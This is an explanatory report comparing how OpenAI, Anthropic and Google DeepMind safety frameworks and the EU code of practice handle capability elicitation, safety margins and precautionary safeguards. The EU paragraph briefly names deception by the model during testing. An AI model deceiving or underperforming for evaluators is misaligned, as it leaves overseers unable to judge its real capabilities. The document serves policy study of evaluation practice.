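AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers of the most capable models. These documents all address elicitation, but in different terms.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the most explicit about method. Its tests are meant to approximate all the capability that the relevant attacker could extract from the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. It also fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

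Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 came closer to requiring a full argument that a model cannot do a task. Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get useful enough results from the model, even after allowing for the greater resources of realistic attackers. It also had to test versions of the model without safety training and make an informal forecast of how much scores might rise with better methods before the next round of tests. Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports in February 2026.

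The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were less demanding about method. The company said it would seek to give models suitable scaffolds, and that it might test more often or change its warning levels if progress made its margin too small.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of weak testing and of deception by the model. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it tools at least equal to those it will have in use. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements, but does not specify its size.

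Tests can be weak even when the framework that governs them is demanding. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it believed the resulting gap was small.

A company that cannot show its model lacks a dangerous capability can add safeguards without first proving that the model is dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, because it could not rule out that they would help someone create biological weapons. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is incapable, which is sensible when a wrong claim could be catastrophic. However, some harmless models will have restrictions they do not need.

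Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and restrict their availability if necessary, so it can now check a company's elicitation. They also point out that the law assigns duties to those who provide, deploy, import or distribute AI systems, but does not clearly cover someone who builds a powerful scaffold around another company's model. The developer may have tested the model honestly with every scaffold that existed at the time, and the person who later builds a better one may have no clear duty to test the result.
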